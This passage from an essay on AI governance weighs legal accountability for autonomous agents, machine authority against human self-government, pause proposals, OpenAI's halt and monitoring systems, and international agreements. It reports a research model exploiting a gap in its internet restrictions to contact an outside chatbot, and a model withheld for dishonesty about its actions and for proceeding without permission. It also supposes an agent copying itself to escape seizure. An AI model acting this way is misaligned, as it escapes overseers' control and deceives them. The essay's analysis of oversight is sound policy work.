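The comparison with ships supports less than full legal personality. Seizing a ship usually works because its owner wants it back and comes to court, but nobody would come for Lucy, and the victim could recover only what was in Lucy's wallet. Unlike a ship, Lucy could also escape seizure by copying itself elsewhere. An ownerless agent seems to require a procedure for suing and stopping it, and someone a court can order to act, such as the company that rents out the server. It does not require the rights to own property and sue people that Salib and Goldstein propose, so those would need a separate justification.

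### Sanctions against a stronger party

Leibo and colleagues want to make sanctions effective by controlling access. Agents would register before doing business, and those that broke the rules would lose their registration. Other agents and the few companies that run the most powerful models would then refuse to serve them. Medieval courts used a similar punishment, outlawry, which withdrew the law's protection from an offender and so did not require a strong police force.

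This might work against agents that depend on other people's models and customers. A superintelligence could run its own model, and might persuade or deceive the machines that were supposed to refuse it. It would also be harder to catch, so the fine would have to be larger. In Nerantzi and Sartor's example, the fine has to exceed 8/p − 2, where p is the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to deter the trader |
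|---|---|
| 20 percent | More than 38 |
| 5 percent | More than 158 |
| 1 percent | More than 798 |
| 0.1 percent | More than 7,998 |

A court cannot take more than an agent owns, so if the trader has 100 units, a fine can deter it only when the chance of detection is above about 8 percent.

States can punish people who are more intelligent than the police because a state has far more people, money and force than any single offender, and because offenders have bodies that the police can find. Whether a machine can be held to account therefore depends on whether it is more capable than everyone who would enforce the rules against it, including other machines. A superintelligence with no equals would be accountable only for as long as it chose to be, but one with equally capable rivals, some of which would enforce a court's rulings, might obey for the same reasons that a rich company does.

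A court can threaten a machine with larger fines if the machine owns more property. But the machine can also use its money to hire lawyers, pay people for help and rent servers in countries where the court has no power, which makes it harder to hold to account.

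## Which decisions people should keep, and the rules for keeping them

A machine that no court can hold to account might still make better decisions than the people it affects. If it does, those people need a reason not to do whatever it tells them. The question is whether the machine has authority, the right to give directions that others ought to follow. Neither power nor expertise is enough to give it that right. A robber with a gun has no right to be obeyed, and someone who asks a good adviser for advice is free to ignore it.

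### The case for obeying

In his influential account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a person should obey an authority if doing so makes them more likely to act on the reasons that already apply to them. For example, a hiker who is caught in fog and wants to get down the mountain alive does best by following a guide who knows the paths. The guide's order replaces the hiker's own weighing of the routes rather than adding one more consideration to it.

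Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, a machine gets 95 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 23 times, and the machine will be right in about 19 of those cases. A person who follows the machine only when its answer looks right will still get 80 right, but one who always follows it will get 95 right.

This argument doesn't require the authority to be human, so a superintelligence would seem to have a claim to obedience on almost every subject. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reaches a similar result about robots obeying people. In its model, a person with imperfect judgement gives orders to a robot, which uses them to estimate what the person wants. If the robot has the right model of what people can want, acting on its estimate always serves the person better than obeying every order.

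If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys more often than it should, and the person might be better off with a blindly obedient one. The paper recommends including too many possible human concerns in the model rather than too few, because irrelevant ones only make the robot more obedient. It also notes that a robot using a standard method of estimation should nearly always obey the first order it receives, so if it is inclined to refuse that order, its model is probably missing something.

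Raz's condition is also hard to check. People can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but no later event will show whether a machine was right that a city should spend less on parks and more on prisons. Nobody can therefore work out how often the machine is right on such questions.

### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he calls the mistake of thinking it does the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know far better than a patient what the patient should eat, but has no right to order the patient to eat it.

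Estlund accepts that some people understand politics better than others, but argues that political authority has to be justifiable to everyone with a reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will not agree on who the experts are. This objection would also apply to machines, because whoever judges that a machine governs well has already decided what counts as governing well. A superintelligence could prove its skill at mathematics to everyone, but this would not settle whether it valued liberty and equality in the right proportions. The objection would no longer apply if all reasonable people came to accept the machine, so it does not rule out machine authority permanently.

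Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) applies Estlund's argument to computer systems. Danaher worries that under "algocracy", or government by algorithm, public decisions will come from systems whose reasoning people cannot follow, leaving people unable to take part in the decisions or contest them. He considered resisting such systems and keeping people involved in them, but concluded that neither was likely to work without sacrificing other things we value. Contesting a decision is also useful because the person affected often knows something the machine's model left out.

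Self-government may also be valuable in itself. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. People ruled by a benevolent superintelligence would be in the same position. Raz's account of authority allows for this concern, since it excludes matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Most people, for example, would rather choose their own spouse than have a more accurate machine choose for them.

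How much people should give up for self-government is much less clear. A country might reasonably accept slightly slower economic growth in order to make its own decisions. But if a machine's health policy would halve the number of children who die, self-government would be far harder to defend to those children's parents.

### A triage system

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it. A machine predicts their chances of survival more accurately than any doctor.

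| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the bed | 40 percent | 20 percent |
| Chance of survival with the bed | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| Further years of life if the patient survives | 50 | 10 |

Raz's argument gives the doctors a strong reason to rely on these predictions, especially when time is short. But the predictions alone do not determine who gets the bed. On average, giving it to the older patient saves more lives (0.5 versus 0.3), while giving it to the younger one adds more years of life (15 versus 5). A hospital that treats the sickest first would choose the older patient.

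Choosing between these rules means ranking people's interests, and more accurate predictions would not make that easier. People should therefore make this choice themselves, publicly and in advance, because they cannot hold a public debate at the bedside. Doctors also need the power to override the machine when they have information it lacks, such as that a patient has refused intensive care. But if they override it whenever they disagree, they will lose most of its benefit, so the hospital should check afterwards whether their overrides helped.

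The opposite failure is that tired doctors approve everything. People can lose control this way even if no machine resists them. A House of Lords Library briefing, drawing on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, describes a passive route to losing control, in which people stop exercising proper oversight.

### A machine that drafts law

Suppose a machine writes a 900-page housing law and predicts its effects better than any ministry can. Members of parliament still vote on the law, so they formally keep the decision. But if they cannot follow the text, their votes are worth no more than an engineer's signature on plans for a bridge the engineer does not understand. The machine will have settled conflicts between tenants, landlords and people who have not yet moved to the city, in clauses that nobody debated.

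Danaher's objection is stronger for lawmaking than for medicine. The law binds everyone, including those who voted against the government, and they cannot switch parliaments as a patient might switch doctors. Legislators already vote for long bills that civil servants wrote and that they have not read themselves, but a committee can question those civil servants and voters can remove the minister. If parliament, the ministry and the courts all relied on the same machine to judge whether the law was working, nobody would be able to discover if it was failing.

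Parliament could instead decide the aims and the main trade-offs in a text short enough to debate, and let the machine draft the details. Independent experts using other systems could look for effects that the text did not authorise, and the law could expire unless parliament renewed it. This would take longer, and some laws would turn out worse than the machine's version.

The two cases suggest that people should keep a decision when it ranks some people's interests above others' or is hard to reverse, even if a machine is better at predicting the results. The decision to train a more capable successor to today's AI systems meets both conditions, because a few companies currently make it themselves while exposing everyone to the risk, and it might be impossible to undo.

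### Reporting, slowing and preparing

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues published proposals for governing these decisions. Two of the co-authors, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, work for companies that would have to follow the proposals. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must make the rules in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking.

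They want governments to consider three sets of measures.

- **Reporting.** Companies would tell governments and outside auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their methods are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. They would also report incidents and explain how they decide to give AI a larger role in research. Current reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or do not specify which figures to report.
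- **Steering.** A company might have to meet conditions before continuing, such as adequate monitoring or a limit on how much its systems' capabilities could rise in a given period. Data centre operators could help to pause particular research jobs. Some automated research might have to run on networks with no outside connection.
- **Preparation.** Governments would write emergency plans, and would give citizens and civil society AI tools for detecting and contesting unlawful uses of AI. Delay is costly here because AI speeds up some dangers more than the defences against them. It could help to design both a virus and a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

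Under the reporting rules, companies would answer to auditors and governments. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing inspectors permanently inside some companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants. But reporting does not itself stop research, so if the inspectors fell behind, the work would continue and the government would learn too late what the reported figures meant.

The limit on capability growth is better in this respect because it slows research to a pace overseers can match. The limit would require an agreed measure of capability, but the index behind METR's estimate for Anthropic may exaggerate progress. Chan and colleagues leave policymakers to decide which companies should face the strictest rules.

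### Anthropic's option to pause

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have an option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. According to Reuters' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), the company said a pause would require agreement among several well-resourced laboratories, and rules on what would start and end it and who would oversee it. A company that stopped alone would mostly hand its lead to others.

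Anthropic compared the problem with nuclear arms control but thought it harder, since a company can hide a training run more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that officials and executives in the United States have argued that any slowdown would give China a decisive advantage. It also reports that some in the industry and the White House say Anthropic exaggerates the risks to slow its rivals.

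Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for the pause only days after filing to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. A company in that position gains from looking responsible and from rules that hold competitors back. These incentives are a good reason to insist on outside verification, but they do not show that a pause would be a mistake.

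Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed this with an essay in September. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) describes a three-step plan. In the first step, the only one the company commits to, outside reviewers such as METR would work inside Anthropic, with their own desks, badges and laptops. The other two steps are requests to the rest of the industry. In November Amodei added principles for legislation, including independent evaluators, audits and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

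Evaluators who work inside an AI company will notice more than visitors do, but being able to publish a warning does not let them halt a training run. METR also had to accept the redaction of much of its best evidence after its work at Anthropic this autumn. For evaluators to do more than observe, the law would have to specify whom they report to and what happens when they object.

### What OpenAI has promised to stop

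OpenAI has paused training twice. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring the company then introduced. Automatic classifiers monitor models and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the staff who receive it have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

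In September a research model exploited a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that monitoring caught this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were confused about whether to stop it, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training again and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

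OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the company can halt a research model without relying on the model's cooperation. The software that runs each model must get permission from a central system before the model produces output. Once someone orders a halt, the system refuses permission, and output ends within 35 seconds. If the central system fails, requests are blocked until it works again. This rule already applies to research on the most advanced models.

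The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop. Staff saw warnings for weeks before the Hugging Face attack and let the work go on, so a faster switch alone would not have prevented it. The 30-minute rule may matter more because it stops work when people do not understand what is happening. It will produce false alarms, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to relax it. The Insider also reports that another AI model monitors training and can order a halt itself, so people may come to depend on a monitor whose judgement they cannot check.

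OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough, and which aviation and nuclear power already use. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, since each new level of capability brings surprises. By November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use and again before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

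These reviews have had at least some effect. OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model this autumn. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Everyone in this chain belongs to OpenAI or the foundation that governs it. This is a weakness because, if they all fell behind or found the delays too expensive, the company's own rules would give no outsider a right to intervene.

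### Duties in law and named supervisors

The European Union's AI Act creates duties to outsiders. It classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, which means their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are relying on the systems too much, and override or stop them. The hospital must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. National regulators enforce these duties and can fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

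The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as triage and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts.

If an overseer in a hospital stops paying attention, the machine keeps running. The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out drafting legislation, though a machine that drafts laws could affect far more people than one that assigns beds. Most of the Act does not apply to testing and development before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows European and Californian law, covers models that outsiders can use but only some internal ones. Human-oversight law therefore barely applies to the decision to let AI build its successor.

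American guidance comes mainly from NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), the federal body that develops technical standards. According to an article in the National Law Review, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations define who oversees each system and stop development safely when the risk is unacceptable. That is the right default, but the framework is voluntary, so an organisation that ignores it does not have to answer to NIST.

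The article uses finance as a model for firmer rules. Brokers must name the people who supervise their staff and automated systems, and cannot escape liability by blaming the software. An AI company could likewise name a senior person responsible for each highly autonomous system, who would answer to the company and its regulator. That person would have the authority to pause the system and enough knowledge to judge when to do so. A system that drafts emails would need little supervision, but a person would have to approve in writing any change a model made to itself and any successor it built.

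The record in finance is mixed. In 2012 faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The regulator could identify who had failed and fined the firm, but only afterwards. A supervisor of self-improving AI might have less time and understand less. If the supervisor could not realistically have known when to intervene, the rule would create the scapegoat that Danaher feared. The rule would work better if it required supervisors to pause a system they no longer understood.

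### The Manchester Compact

National rules also leave open what happens when a company or country elsewhere moves faster. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to conclude when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

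The call followed a letter from the AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's finding that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute was "highly uncertain" about its forecast that capabilities could outrun oversight. According to Inc. Russia's report on the letter, the average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who did nothing but check that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. The institute expects companies to hand the checking to other AI systems, and warns that the errors those systems miss could carry over into later generations of AI.

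The Compact does not yet say who would answer to whom. The institute's first standards will be voluntary. Inc. Russia reports the institute's complaint that developers now set their own limits on danger, which outsiders often cannot check. The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act. The United States, where the leading Western laboratories are based, is another obstacle. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

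A compact could still be useful if some countries did not join. Shared rules on reporting incidents would help regulators in the countries that signed, and a common definition of an adequate safety case would make it harder for a company to seek out the country with the weakest requirements. But the compact could not slow an intelligence explosion in a country that had not signed.

### Control by a few people

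Better oversight would not solve the problem Trump's post raises, which is that keeping decisions with humans might mean leaving them to very few people. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while none of them can vastly outthink the others. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and police, any of whom can refuse. If machines did those jobs and obeyed one person, that protection would disappear, and perfect control of the machines would then increase the danger.

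Measures to slow AI could concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism might let a government slow every company except its favourite. A pause could also preserve the leaders' advantage, with the leaders keeping their best systems for their own use. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), accused Anthropic of doing roughly this in June by using its top model for research while barring others from doing so. He proposed instead that everyone except the leading laboratory be allowed to use that laboratory's best model to develop better ones.

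Howard thought the rule would, by definition, stop the most advanced models from improving, but a rival could use the top model to build a better one and take the lead, and another could then do the same. The rule would keep the leading companies close together, which might help prevent any one of them from dominating. It would also spread dangerous abilities, including the hacking skills that led Anthropic to restrict access to its Mythos model.

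In June, OpenAI said that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέτει θέμα παγκόσμιας επιβράδυνσης στην ανάπτυξη frontier AI* (2026). Estlund's argument supports this, since the companies' expertise does not give them the right to impose risks on everyone else. But an elected government can also misuse control over AI. A regulator would be harder to capture if it answered to the legislature and the courts as well as to the president or prime minister, or if it had to publish its reasons for stopping one company and not another. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027. It will have none of these protections unless the companies invite outsiders to run it.

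The remaining objection is that caution delays benefits. Suppose that more advanced AI would save a million lives a year through new medicines. A year's pause would then lead to a million deaths that those medicines would have prevented. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the pause would still be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 8,000. But nobody can estimate such small changes in probability, and the same calculation would justify delaying almost anything that could conceivably end in disaster. The case for a pause therefore has to rest on evidence that the danger is substantial and that people would use the extra time to reduce it.
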